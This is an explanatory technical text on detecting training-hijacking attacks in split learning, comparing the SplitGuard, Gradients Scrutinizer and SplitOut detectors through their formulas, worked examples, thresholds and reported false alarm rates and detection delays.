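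$$S = \frac{\theta_F\,d_F - \theta_0\,d_0}{d_F+d_0+\varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Without it, $S$ is a weighted average of $\theta_F$ and $-\theta_0$, with the length differences as weights. $S$ therefore lies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and it stays the same if every gradient doubles in length.

Honest values of $S$ vary from one task to another, so the client converts them to a scale from 0 to 1:

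$$SG = \sigma(\alpha S)^{\beta}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps large positive numbers to values near 1 and large negative numbers to values near 0. A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve steeper, and a larger $\beta$ lowers every score below 1.

Suppose that $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$, the values Erdoğan and colleagues used, and that two random halves of the ordinary gradients differ by an angle of 0.3 radians (about 17°) and a length of 0.1. Under an honest server, the wrong-label gradients might differ from the ordinary ones by 1.2 radians and 0.8 in length. Then

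$$S = \frac{1.2\times0.8 - 0.3\times0.1}{0.8+0.1} \approx 1.03, \qquad SG = \sigma(7.23) \approx 0.999.$$

Under a hijacker, the wrong labels have no effect and the differences stay near the baseline, say 0.35 radians and 0.12:

$$S = \frac{0.35\times0.12 - 0.3\times0.1}{0.12+0.1} \approx 0.055, \qquad SG = \sigma(0.38) \approx 0.59.$$

If the two comparisons were equal, $S$ would be 0 and the score 0.5. The hijacked runs tended to score higher, though their average stayed below 0.8. Sample size may be part of the reason. With one wrong-label batch for every nine ordinary ones, $F$ is much smaller than $R_1$ or $R_2$, so its average is noisier. That average will usually differ from the average of $R$ by more than the averages of $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ from each other, even when the labels make no difference.

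### Setting α, β and the threshold

The curve preserves the order of the scores, so for a client that judges one score at a time, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the threshold amount to a single cut-off on $S$. With $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$, a threshold of 0.9 means a cut-off of about 0.31. The settings matter more when the client averages several scores. No score can exceed 1, so one very high value of $S$ cannot make up for several low ones.

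Erdoğan and colleagues suggest that a client that knows the design of the server's layers can tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in advance by simulation. The client trains the whole network on some of its own data, once with a simulated honest server and once with a simulated server that replaces the labels with random ones. The random-label server can stand in for the hijacker because the client's labels don't affect either server's gradients. The client then adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ until the honest values of $S$ map close to 1 and the random-label values close to 0. In the worked cases above, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 would leave the honest score at 0.996 and reduce the hijacked one from 0.59 to 0.07. With scores this far apart, the client can use a fairly high threshold, such as 0.95.

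A client that does not know the server's architecture cannot rehearse and must choose the settings by hand. Erdoğan and colleagues recommend starting from $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$, which they used on all four image sets. They warn against extreme values, which can turn the curve into a sudden jump or leave no score near 1. To allow for the extra uncertainty, the client can lower the threshold or wait longer before deciding.

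Neither procedure aims at a particular false alarm rate, though a client that can rehearse often enough could get one from the conformal rule.

### How often it was right

Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitGuard over 100 runs of the first pass through the training data, with a hijacking server and with an honest one. They chose the first pass because it is the hardest time to detect anything. Every wrong-label batch had all its labels randomised, and the threshold was 0.9. Scoring started at batch 20 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, batch 50 on CIFAR-10 and batch 100 on CIFAR-100. They compared several decision rules, which they call policies:

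- Fast raises the alarm as soon as one score is below 0.9.
- Avg-10 and Avg-20 raise it when the average of the last 10 or 20 scores is below 0.9.
- Voting splits the scores into groups of five, ten groups by default, and raises the alarm when most of the group averages are below 0.9.

All of them caught every hijack, so by the bound for error-free tests, the true miss rate of each is probably below 3 per cent for this attack on these images. Their false alarm rates differed greatly. The table lists these rates and the average step at which the alarm went off in hijacked runs, converted from shares of the pass.

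| Policy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1%, step 15 | 9%, step 15 | 20%, step 86 | 90%, step 94 |
| Avg-10 | 0%, step 131 | 3%, step 131 | 29%, step 156 | 75%, step 109 |
| Avg-20 | 0%, step 225 | 1%, step 225 | 21%, step 258 | 45%, step 203 |
| Voting | 0%, step 516 | 0%, step 516 | 2%, step 547 | 11%, step 508 |

Fast falsely accused the server in 90 per cent of honest runs on CIFAR-100 because a single score below 0.9 is enough for an accusation. The plotted honest scores are close to 1 because the plots average five runs, which hides brief dips. Averaging over 20 scores smooths out many of these dips and halves the false alarm rate.

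Most of the delay is simply the time it takes to collect scores. Voting needs 50 of them, and with one wrong-label batch in ten that takes about 500 steps, however obvious the attack. A client could shorten the wait by sending wrong labels more often, at the cost of giving up more of its data. (Some of the published delays seem to leave out the ignored batches at the start. Fast could not have raised an alarm at step 94 on CIFAR-100 if scoring began at 100, and the real Voting alarm there probably came nearer step 600 than 508, over three quarters of the way through the pass.)

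### What the attacker had by then

Erdoğan and colleagues also stopped the hijack at the average point where each policy raised an alarm, and examined the images the server could reconstruct by then. Under Fast, the server recovered little more than random noise. They suggest this policy for clients who have very sensitive data, already distrust the server and can tolerate false alarms. Voting gave the server much more time before the alarm, but its reconstructions of images from the CIFAR datasets still lacked the originals' distinguishing features. Its reconstructions of digits and clothing were more accurate after the same number of steps.

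A client with data as simple as MNIST doesn't need to wait for Voting. Avg-10 gave no false alarms there and caught the hijack around step 131, well before the server could reconstruct digits clearly, which takes about 1,000 steps. The choice is harder with data like CIFAR-100, where only the slowest policy has a tolerable false alarm rate. Erdoğan and colleagues find the delay acceptable because the hijack is also slower on complex images.

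That holds for their four image sets, but it may not hold in general. Labels that are hard to learn slow SplitGuard down, but the hijack's speed depends on how hard the pictures are to reconstruct. Chest X-rays, for example, look much alike, which probably makes them easier for a decoder to reconstruct, while the diagnosis can be hard to learn. On such data the hijack could finish before the scores settle. A client can add random noise to the gradients it receives, a form of differential privacy. Erdoğan and colleagues cite experiments in which this delayed the hijack but did not stop it.

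### A low score can also mean that the network has not learned enough

Most of the false alarms came from the network's random behaviour early in training. The client can check for this explanation by estimating how much the wrong labels ought to matter. Let $A$ be the network's accuracy on ordinary batches and $L$ the number of classes. If the client changes a share $B_F$ of the labels in a batch, the expected accuracy on that batch is

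$$A_F = A\,(1-B_F) + \frac{B_F\,(1-A)}{L}.$$

The first term covers the examples that keep their true labels. The second covers examples that the network gets wrong and whose new label happens to match the network's wrong guess. (The formula treats every changed label as false. If the client drew new labels completely at random, one in $L$ would be correct by luck, and accuracy on a fully randomised batch would be $1/L$ for any network.)

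An MNIST network with 98 per cent accuracy should drop to about 92 per cent when the client changes 4 of the 64 labels in a batch, and to 0.2 per cent when it changes all of them. The full CIFAR-100 network reached only 22.9 per cent under honest training in the experiment with the linear classifier, so changing 4 labels would reduce its accuracy to 21.5 per cent, and changing all 64 to 0.8 per cent. Changing a few labels per batch is therefore enough to test the server on MNIST but almost useless on CIFAR-100. Clients may still prefer to change only a few labels where that works, because the test is then less conspicuous.

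When the score is low, the client compares $A_F$ with $A$. If they are close, even an honest server would have received a low score. The client should then randomise more labels or, if it already randomises all of them, keep training and test again later. It can also discard more of the early gradients. If $A_F$ is far below $A$, a low score means the server is probably hijacking the training, and the client should stop.

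The client needs an estimate of $A$ for this test. It can observe the accuracy directly in the U-shaped arrangement, or train the whole network on its own data if it knows the architecture. Otherwise, it can fit a linear classifier to its embeddings and use the classifier's accuracy as a rough lower bound on $A$, although the classifier is no good for detecting a hijack. Local training seems the safest option, because a hijack could keep the observed accuracy low and leave the client waiting for a network that never improves.

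The policies in the table did not include this check. Erdoğan and colleagues expect it to reduce false alarms, but they did not measure by how much. It would also delay some true alarms, and the client would keep sending embeddings while it waits.

### What the test costs, and who can run it

The client ignores the gradients from wrong-label batches, but an honest server does not know which labels are wrong and trains its own layers on them. Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, object to SplitGuard partly for this reason, saying that it lowers the accuracy of the finished network. Measurements by Erdoğan and colleagues suggest that the drop in accuracy is small. They gave wrong labels to one batch in ten and trained for three passes with a single layer on the client's side, so almost the whole network was on the server and learned from the wrong labels.

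| Accuracy after three passes | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SplitGuard | 98.7% | 89.6% | 64.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 of 64 labels randomised | 98.9% | 89.2% | 66.4% | 38.2% |
| All 64 labels randomised | 98.9% | 89.4% | 63.3% | 35.9% |

These are averages of ten runs, and the changes go in both directions, so most of them are probably due to chance. With this much noise, a loss of half a point could easily go unnoticed. Losses might also be larger for a client with little data, which can less easily spare a tenth of its batches.

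SplitGuard adds a modest amount of computing time. A pass through CIFAR-10 took 24.2 seconds with it and 19.7 without, an increase of 22 per cent. The client only needs to store a running sum and an average length for each of the three sets, not the old gradients. One gradient took up about 2.3 kilobytes in these tests.

Whether a client can use SplitGuard depends more on its control over the training than on its computing power. Erdoğan and colleagues consider a group of hospitals that have agreed on the network among themselves to be the best case, since each hospital can run honest training beforehand and set its own threshold. If the clients trust each other, one of them can run the test for all, which limits the number of wrong labels. A data owner working with an outside researcher's server may not know the architecture, but it can still change the labels because it prepares its own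 batches. Phone users are in the worst position. The app's developer runs the server and also writes the code on the phone, so SplitGuard would have to be built into the phone's operating system in a way the developer couldn't bypass.

In the later *SplitOut* paper, Erdoğan and colleagues themselves list the number of settings the client has to choose as a weakness of SplitGuard. Fu and colleagues found an example of this weakness when they retested SplitGuard on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of celebrity portraits, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 2$. The plain hijack scored low on all three. But when the client randomised only 16 of the 64 labels in a batch, some honest runs on the portraits scored as low as hijacked ones.

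The problem was that SplitGuard treats a batch as a unit. With 16 wrong labels, three quarters of the examples counted in $F$ have correct labels, which shrinks the difference the client is looking for. Fu and colleagues corrected this by sorting single examples instead of whole batches, which is possible because the server returns a separate gradient for each example's embedding. Scores from honest training then stayed well above those from hijacked training on all three sets, even with only 5 per cent of the labels wrong.

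They also showed that a dishonest server can evade SplitGuard, whether or not it receives the labels. A high score is therefore good evidence that the server is not running the plain hijack, but it doesn't rule out a dishonest server that expects the test.

In their 2026 survey of split learning for language models, Liu and colleagues still present SplitGuard as a representative way of monitoring gradients, though they do not mark it as designed for or tested on such models. Erdoğan and colleagues argue that it should work for text as well as images, since a client can change the labels of any kind of data. However, all the error rates above come from small images.

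## Can a client judge the server from its gradients alone?

In the 2023 paper that criticised SplitGuard, Fu and colleagues proposed an alternative detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, which does not change the training. The client uses only correct labels and compares the gradients it receives against one another.

The detector assumes that when a server honestly trains a classifier, the gradients for two pictures with the same label tend to resemble each other more than the gradients for two pictures with different labels. A hijacker's loss doesn't depend on the labels, so its gradients should be about equally similar whether or not the labels match.

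### Why same-label gradients resemble each other

An untrained network might give each of the ten digits a 10 per cent chance. For any image of a 3, the output gradient (predicted probabilities minus the label) is then −0.9 in the position for 3 and 0.1 in the other nine positions, so two images of a 3 get identical gradients. The gradient for an image of an 8 has its −0.9 in the position for 8.

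Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, measures the resemblance:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the untrained network, the gradients for two threes have a similarity of 1, and those for a three and an eight have a similarity of −0.11.

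Same-label gradients become less similar as the network learns. Suppose the network is 90 per cent sure that each of two images shows a three, but assigns the remaining 10 per cent to eight for one image and to five for the other. The similarity of their gradients is then only 0.5. The signal is therefore strong early in training, when the client most needs it and SplitGuard's signal is weakest.

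The gradients that the client compares have passed backwards through the server's layers, which can distort these angles. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022), which studied how a curious party could infer private labels by grouping similar gradients, derived the effect for the last hidden layer and measured it further back. With gradients from the last layer and one labelled example per class, the attack recovered every label in six image sets. With gradients from just behind the first layer, it still recovered 99.9 per cent of the labels on MNIST, but only 74.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 22.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. Random guessing on CIFAR-100 would get about 1 per cent right, so some signal remains, though much less.

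In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in the gradients for a network's weights. At the start of training, images of the same class had aligned gradients, while images of different classes showed no consistent alignment. Once the network began to overfit (fit details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones), the same-class alignment faded towards zero. The premise may therefore fail late in a long training run, even with an honest server.

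### Three measurements

After each batch, the client computes the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients and sorts the results into a same-label set and a different-label set. A batch of 64 contains 2,016 pairs. With ten equally common classes, about 200 of those pairs share a label.

The set gap at step $i$ is the difference between the averages of the two sets:

$$G_i = \bar S^{\,\text{same}}_i - \bar S^{\,\text{diff}}_i$$

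A small example is a batch of two threes and two eights, where each gradient has only two numbers. The threes have gradients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the eights have (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both same-label pairs have a similarity of 0.8. The four different-label pairs have similarities of 0, −0.6, 0.6 and 0, which average 0, so the gap is 0.8.

Now suppose a server sent the same four gradients, but they were unrelated to the labels. There are three ways to divide them into two pairs, each equally likely to match the labels. One gives a gap of 0.8 and the other two give −0.4, so the average gap is zero.

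The fitting error measures how smoothly the similarities change from step to step. Fu and colleagues expect a hijack to be less steady than honest training, because the hijacker trains the client's layers against a second network that keeps changing in response. The client fits one quadratic curve, $P(i) = ai^2 + bi + c$, to the same-label averages so far and another to the different-label averages. The error is the typical distance between the averages and their curve, itself averaged over the two curves:

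$$E_n = \frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(P_{\text{same}}(i)-\bar S^{\,\text{same}}_i\big)^2}+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(P_{\text{diff}}(i)-\bar S^{\,\text{diff}}_i\big)^2}\right)$$

The overlapping ratio $V_i$ measures how much the range of same-label similarities overlaps the range of different-label ones, after the client removes the most extreme values from each set. It is the length of the overlap divided by the total length the two ranges cover. If same-label similarities run from 0.5 to 0.9 and different-label ones from 0.1 to 0.6, the ranges share a length of 0.1 and cover 0.8, so the ratio is 0.125. The ratio should be low in honest training and high during a hijack.

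### The combined score

The client combines the three measurements into a score between 0 and 1, using the same S-shaped function $\sigma$ as SplitGuard. With the settings that Fu and colleagues chose, the score at step $n$ is

$$DS_n = \sigma\big(6\,(\hat G\,\hat E\,\hat V - 0.8)\big),$$

$$\hat G = G_n^{0.8},\qquad \hat E = -\ln(9E_n+e^{-3}),\qquad \hat V = -\ln(0.1V_n+e^{-1}).$$

A score below 0.49 points to a hijack.

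Suppose an honest run has the gap of 0.8 from the example, a fitting error of 0.02 and an overlapping ratio of 0.1. The three factors are then about 0.84, 1.47 and 0.97, so their product is 1.20 and the score is 0.92. A hijacked run with a gap of 0.05, a fitting error of 0.05 and an overlapping ratio of 0.9 has a product of 0.05 and a score of 0.01.

The fitting error affects the score much more than the overlap does. The overlap factor only varies between 0.76 and 1, so even complete overlap lowers the product by less than a quarter. But once the fitting error exceeds about 0.11, $\hat E$ becomes negative and the score falls below 0.01, however well the gradients separate by label. An honest run whose similarities fluctuate sharply would therefore set off the alarm.

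An honest server also needs a large enough gap to score above 0.49. The gap would have to be about 0.19 even if the similarities followed their curves perfectly and the two ranges did not overlap, and about 0.48 with the more realistic fitting error and overlap of the honest example.

A client that implements the detector also needs a rule for negative gaps, because a negative number raised to the power 0.8 is not a real number. Fu and colleagues treat the gap as always positive. It should be positive in honest training, but in a hijack it could easily fall below zero by chance. Replacing negative gaps with zero would give these steps a score of about 0.01, which suits the detector's purpose.

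### What the proofs establish

Fu and colleagues support their premise with a mathematical argument. They first claim that a hijacker's gradients have the same average for every label, because the hijacker's loss contains no label. They then claim that an honest server's averages differ between labels. If the averages were equal, they reason, training would move the embeddings of all classes by the same amount, and the network would never learn to tell the classes apart. They conclude that the expected difference between same-label and different-label inner products is zero for a hijacker and non-zero for an honest server. (The inner product, $u\cdot v$, is the top half of the cosine formula.)

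The claim about the hijacker doesn't follow. A server that returned each embedding as its gradient would use no labels, but threes and eights would still get different average gradients because their embeddings differ. A real hijacker's gradients also depend on the embeddings, so their averages can differ between classes too.

A loss that doesn't use labels guarantees only that a given picture would get the same gradient under any label. SplitGuard tests this directly by changing a picture's label. Gradients Scrutinizer compares different pictures, so differences in what they show can look like effects of their labels.

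The argument about honest training also has problems. The client's embeddings don't have to move apart for the full network to learn, since the server's layers could learn to separate them where they are. Even if the average gradients for two labels differ, the expected difference between same-label and different-label inner products can still be zero. Suppose the average gradient is $\mu_3 = (1,0)$ for threes and $\mu_8 = (1,1)$ for eights. For a three, the expected inner product is $\mu_3\cdot\mu_3 = 1$ with another three and $\mu_3\cdot\mu_8 = 1$ with an eight, so the expected difference is zero.

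This last problem is easy to fix, because the detector pools pairs from all classes. Starting from an eight, the difference is $\mu_8\cdot\mu_8 - \mu_8\cdot\mu_3 = 2 - 1 = 1$, so the average over the two digits is 0.5. In general, if all classes are equally common,

$$\text{expected difference} = \tfrac12 \times \text{the average of } \lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2 \text{ over all pairs of labels } a\neq b.$$

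This is positive whenever any two class averages differ. The same formula describes the set gap if the client first scales every gradient to length 1, because the inner product then equals the cosine similarity.

But the formula also applies to hijackers. The expected gap depends on how far apart the class averages are, and a hijacker's averages can differ too. The detector works only if honest servers produce much larger gaps than hijackers, which has to be shown by experiment. The difference between their gaps could be small when the classes look very unlike each other, as in a network that sorts chest X-rays from brain scans.

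Fu and colleagues found support for the detector on ordinary image sets. They plotted the similarities under an honest and a hijacking server on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, and the two kinds of training were easy to tell apart on all four. On CIFAR-10, each of the three measurements was enough on its own. In harder cases a single measurement could fail, but the combined score still worked.

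### One threshold for several image sets

The score has seven settings, all shown as numbers in the formulas above, and the threshold is an eighth. Fu and colleagues chose all eight on Fashion-MNIST, using the attack in their paper that was hardest to tell from honest training. They adjusted the settings until the gap and the fitting error contributed about equally to the score. They then set the threshold at 0.49 to leave as much room as possible on both sides, much as a support vector machine, a standard classification method, places its boundary.

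The threshold therefore comes from honest and attacked runs together. Unlike a threshold set at a quantile of honest scores, it is not chosen to give a particular false alarm rate.

Fu and colleagues then used the same eight numbers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. This is a fairer test than tuning the detector on each set, and the best evidence that a client could use the detector without a trial training run first. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, by comparison, had SplitGuard ignore a different number of early batches on different image sets.

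In the later *SplitOut* paper, which presents a competing detector, Erdoğan and colleagues call Gradients Scrutinizer fragile because it has many settings, and expect it to generalise poorly to new situations. Fu and colleagues' results on four further image sets are some evidence against this criticism, but they changed little besides the images. They used the same ResNet each time, split at the same layer and trained with the same learning rates in batches of 64. Shabbir and colleagues warn that detectors of this kind depend heavily on the network's design and the training setup, since both affect what information the gradients carry.

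In its vertical-learning experiments, *URVFL* (2024) switched to an average score with a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.49, because unstable scores had led to frequent misjudgments.

### How early the alarm came

Fu and colleagues start scoring at step 50, so that the quadratic curves have at least 50 points to fit, and base each decision on the last ten scores. They don't specify whether the client averages the scores or takes a vote. The detector caught the hijack on all four image sets at step 59, the first step at which it could make a decision. SplitGuard's Avg-10 policy, which also uses ten scores, took until about step 156 on CIFAR-10, though with different training settings.

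At step 59 the server could reconstruct almost nothing. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original images and the reconstructions. SSIM is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Image set | Hijack stopped by the detector | Hijack left to run |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.45 |

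The alarm comes so early that a client could wait several times as long before deciding and still be safe. The client could use the extra steps to average more scores and reduce false alarms.

Fu and colleagues also tested dishonest servers designed to evade the detector, and it caught all of them before they could reconstruct anything meaningful.

### Batch size, uneven classes and the split layer

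The number of same-label pairs falls quickly as batches get smaller. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 32 has about 50 such pairs and a batch of 16 has about 12, which makes the averages noisier. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues saw no obvious difference between batches of 64 and 32. With batches of 16, the similarities fluctuated more and the detector performed worse, though they still judged it effective.

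A large number of classes should have the same effect. A batch of 64 from CIFAR-100 contains only about 20 same-label pairs. Fu and colleagues did not test Gradients Scrutinizer on CIFAR-100, which would have been a valuable test because it was also the hardest set for SplitGuard. ImageNet is usually divided into 1,000 classes, which would leave about two same-label pairs per batch, but Fu and colleagues do not state how many classes they used.

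To test the detector on uneven data, Fu and colleagues drew the share of each class in MNIST and CIFAR-10 at random. On both sets, the similarities fluctuated more and the same-label and different-label values were less clearly separated, but only the MNIST scores clearly got worse. The detector also worked on CelebA, which is already uneven. Very uneven medical data could be harder. If one picture in 100 shows a disease, a batch of 64 will often contain no two pictures that show it, and the same-label average will come almost entirely from pictures of healthy patients.

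The position of the split made little difference. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues split the network at each of the four layers that Pasquini and colleagues had used for the hijack, and the detector worked at all four.

They also tried three forms of split learning in which many clients train with the server in parallel. In one, 100 clients each trained for ten steps at a time, then the system averaged ten of their models and gave every client the result. In the other two, 200 clients communicated with the server at random. Detection on CIFAR-10 was about as good as when clients took turns. A client that detects a hijack is meant to stop and warn the others immediately, which can protect the whole group, but a single false alarm can also end an honest collaboration for everyone.

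The tests cover only image classification. The detector needs classes to form its same-label pairs, so it does not directly apply to a network that predicts a quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure. Liu and colleagues say it resists evasion and does not harm accuracy, but they do not mark either it or SplitGuard as designed for or tested on language models.

### The missing false alarm rate

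Fu and colleagues present their results almost entirely as curves of the score over time, one for the honest server and one for the attacker. They don't report a false alarm rate over repeated honest runs or a miss rate over repeated attacks.

The curves show a clear separation, but they are weak evidence of how often the detector would accuse an honest server. If each curve comes from one run and no honest run set off the alarm, the four main image sets provide four honest runs without an error, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 53 per cent. Including the tests of batch size, uneven data, split layers and parallel training gives 14 honest runs and lowers the bound to 19 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, since the scores of honest and hijacked runs were usually well apart. But SplitGuard's averaged curves on CIFAR-100 also looked reassuring, even though it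 raised many false alarms there.

A client with enough computing power could measure the rate itself by simulating honest training many times, and then replace 0.49 with a threshold suited to its own data. The simulations would also give it honest gradients to compare directly with the server's.

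## Can a client learn what honest gradients look like by rehearsing the training?

SplitOut uses such a simulation as its only source of knowledge about honest training. Before the collaboration starts, the client briefly trains the whole network alone and stores the gradients. It then compares each gradient from the real server with the stored ones and treats it as suspicious if it lies unusually far from them. *Defense Mechanisms Against Training-Hijacking Attacks in Split Learning* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) first presented the method as a companion to SplitGuard. It had its own name by the time they presented it at a cryptography conference in September 2024.

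SplitOut never sends a wrong label, so the server cannot notice the test. It also ignores the labels when it compares gradients, so in principle it could monitor a network that predicts a quantity, which Gradients Scrutinizer cannot do. Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitOut only on image classification.

### The rehearsal

1. The client takes a small share of its data, 1 per cent in the recommended setting, and trains a complete local copy of the network on it for one pass.
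2. It stores the gradient from each batch.
3. Once the real training begins, it scores every gradient it receives against the stored ones and labels it normal or suspicious.
4. It stops training if most of the last ten labels are suspicious, and makes no decision before it has ten.

With batches of 64, one per cent comes to about nine batches for MNIST and about eight for the two CIFAR sets. The client therefore learns what honest training looks like from only eight or nine gradients, all from the very start of a single run.

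The client has to know the design of the server's layers, though not their weights, and needs enough computing power to train them. Needing that much computing power seems to defeat the purpose of split learning, but Erdoğan and colleagues reply that hospitals and universities may join a collaboration more for the other parties' data than for their computers.

Even a small rehearsal noticeably lengthens training. With 1 per cent of the data, SplitOut added about 35 per cent to the training time on three of the image sets and about 55 per cent on CIFAR-100, while SplitGuard added less than 10 per cent in the same comparison. Training on a hundredth of the data should not take that long, so much of the extra time presumably goes to fixed overhead and scoring the gradients. Storage is a smaller problem, since a full pass of 938 gradients would take up about 2 megabytes at the 2.3 kilobytes per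 gradient measured for SplitGuard.

### The local outlier factor

The score that SplitOut uses, the local outlier factor, comes from database research. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed it in *LOF* in 2000 to measure how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. They illustrated the need for it with 400 loosely scattered points, 100 tightly packed ones, and a stray point just outside the tight group. The stray point is closer to its neighbours than the loosely scattered points are to theirs, so no fixed distance limit can flag it without also flagging the whole loose group. Comparing densities can flag it alone, because its surroundings are much sparser than those of its neighbours.

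The client chooses a number of neighbours, $k$, and computes the score of a new gradient $p$ as follows:

1. For each stored gradient $o$, it finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest of the other stored gradients. This is the $k$-distance of $o$, written $d_k(o)$.
2. It finds the $k$ stored gradients nearest to $p$, written $N(p)$. For each one it takes the reachability distance, which is the ordinary distance $d(p,o)$ or the neighbour's $k$-distance, whichever is larger:

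$$r(p,o) = \max\big(d_k(o),\, d(p,o)\big)$$

3. The density around $p$ is 1 divided by the average reachability distance:

$$\rho(p) = \left(\frac1k\sum_{o\in N(p)} r(p,o)\right)^{-1}$$

4. The client works out the density around each neighbour in the same way, using only stored gradients. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the density around $p$:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(p) = \frac{\frac1k\sum_{o\in N(p)}\rho(o)}{\rho(p)}$$

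A score near 1 means that the area around $p$ is about as dense as the areas around its neighbours, and a score of 5 means that it is a fifth as dense.

Suppose, for example, that gradients are single numbers, the stored ones are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $k=2$. The $k$-distances are 2, 1, 1 and 2. Each stored point has one reachability distance of 1 and one of 2, which average 1.5, so the density around each point is 2/3.

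A new point at 10 has 3 and 2 as its nearest neighbours, at distances of 7 and 8. Both distances are larger than the neighbours' $k$-distances, so the average is 7.5 and the density is 1/7.5. The score is (2/3) × 7.5 = 5.0. A new point at 1.5 is 0.5 away from its neighbours, 1 and 2, but each of them has a $k$-distance of 1, so the calculation uses 1 instead of 0.5. The density is then 1 and the score is 0.67.

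Without the replacement in step 2, a new gradient that happened to fall very close to a few stored ones would appear to have extremely dense surroundings.

Erdoğan and colleagues print this step differently, with the $k$-distance of $p$ in place of the neighbour's. None of the $k$ nearest neighbours is farther from $p$ than that, so the larger of the two numbers would always be the $k$-distance of $p$, and the smoothing would disappear. In the example, the two scores would change from 5.0 and 0.67 to 6.0 and 0.5. This is probably only a slip in the text, because the software they used follows the original definition. The scikit-learn page *sklearn.neighbors.LocalOutlierFactor* includes a small example in which one point scores 73.37. The original formula gives that score, whereas the SplitOut paper's would give 74.84.

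### The cut-off

The SplitOut paper calls a gradient an outlier if its score is above 1. That would be a very strict rule, since ordinary points score just above or below 1. By default, scikit-learn flags only scores above 1.5. A new point at 4 in the example scores 1.33, so only the paper's rule would flag it. A client that reimplements the detector from the paper alone could therefore get many more false alarms than Erdoğan and colleagues did.

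Breunig and colleagues prove that if the largest reachability distance within a cluster is $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest, every point deep inside the cluster scores between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Such a point can therefore score above 1.5 only if the largest reachability distance is more than 1.5 times the smallest.

SplitOut's rehearsal supplies gradients for comparison but does not set the threshold. The default threshold is a general-purpose number that does not correspond to any particular false alarm rate, so a client that wants a specific rate would still have to calibrate the threshold on further honest runs.

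The client also has to run the library in the mode that compares new points with a clean collection. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* distinguishes this from searching for odd points within a mixed collection, where outliers that form a dense cluster can look normal. The choice matters because a dishonest server might send hundreds of similar gradients. When each is compared only with the clean collection, they never count as each other's neighbours.

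### As many neighbours as possible

The library's guide suggests 20 neighbours as a reasonable general choice. Erdoğan and colleagues instead set $k$ to one less than the number of stored gradients, the highest possible value, because it consistently worked best in their experiments. The client then doesn't have to choose $k$, but this setting also changes what the score measures.

With the highest $k$, every other stored gradient counts as a neighbour of $o$, so the $k$-distance of $o$ is the distance to the stored gradient farthest from it. Write this distance as $R_o$. When there are many stored gradients, the score is approximately

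$$\mathrm{LOF}(p) \approx \frac{\text{average of } \max\big(R_o,\, d(p,o)\big)}{\text{average of } R_o}.$$

If $p$ is about equally far from all the stored gradients, the client flags it when that distance is more than 1.5 times the average $R_o$. The score then measures how far a gradient lies outside the whole cloud of honest ones, so it is no longer really local and would miss the stray point beside the tight group in Breunig and colleagues' illustration. This limitation matters little if honest gradients form a single cloud.

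A weakness of the formula is that one stray gradient in the rehearsal increases $R_o$ for all the others, making the detector more tolerant in every direction. A longer rehearsal is more likely to contain a stray gradient.

### Why distances still work in many dimensions

Each gradient is a long list of numbers, which is normally bad for methods based on distance because random points in a space with many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. This is one form of the curse of dimensionality.

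The problem is much smaller if honest and hijacked gradients differ in how widely they spread. Suppose that every honest gradient has length 1, every hijacked one has length 2, and they all point in unrelated directions, which in many dimensions means almost at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distances are:

- $\sqrt{1+1}\approx1.41$ between two honest gradients
- $\sqrt{1+4}\approx2.24$ between an honest gradient and a hijacked one
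- $\sqrt{4+4}\approx2.83$ between two hijacked gradients

A new honest gradient scores about 1, and a hijacked one scores 2.24/1.41, or about 1.58. It helps here that the distances are nearly equal, since this keeps honest scores close to 1.

Erdoğan and colleagues found the same ordering of distances in real gradients from CIFAR-10. They drew five random sets of each kind of gradient and averaged the distances between them. Honest gradients were closest to one another, and hijacked gradients were closer to honest ones than to other hijacked ones. In two-dimensional plots, the honest gradients formed a dense cluster with the hijacked ones spread around it. The plots are weaker evidence than the measured distances because t-SNE, the method used to draw them, does not preserve distances faithfully.

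These measurements explain why the detector worked in the experiments, but they don't show that every hijack must produce widely spread gradients. SplitGuard's wrong-label test has a firmer basis in this respect.

### An alarm after ten gradients

Erdoğan and colleagues carried out 100 honest and 100 hijacked training runs on each image set, all covering the first pass through the data. With a 1 per cent share and a window of ten, SplitOut caught every plain hijack. It usually raised the alarm at about step 10, the earliest point at which the client could decide, which was roughly 1 per cent of the way through the pass. At that stage, the server's reconstructions had almost no structural similarity to the private images.

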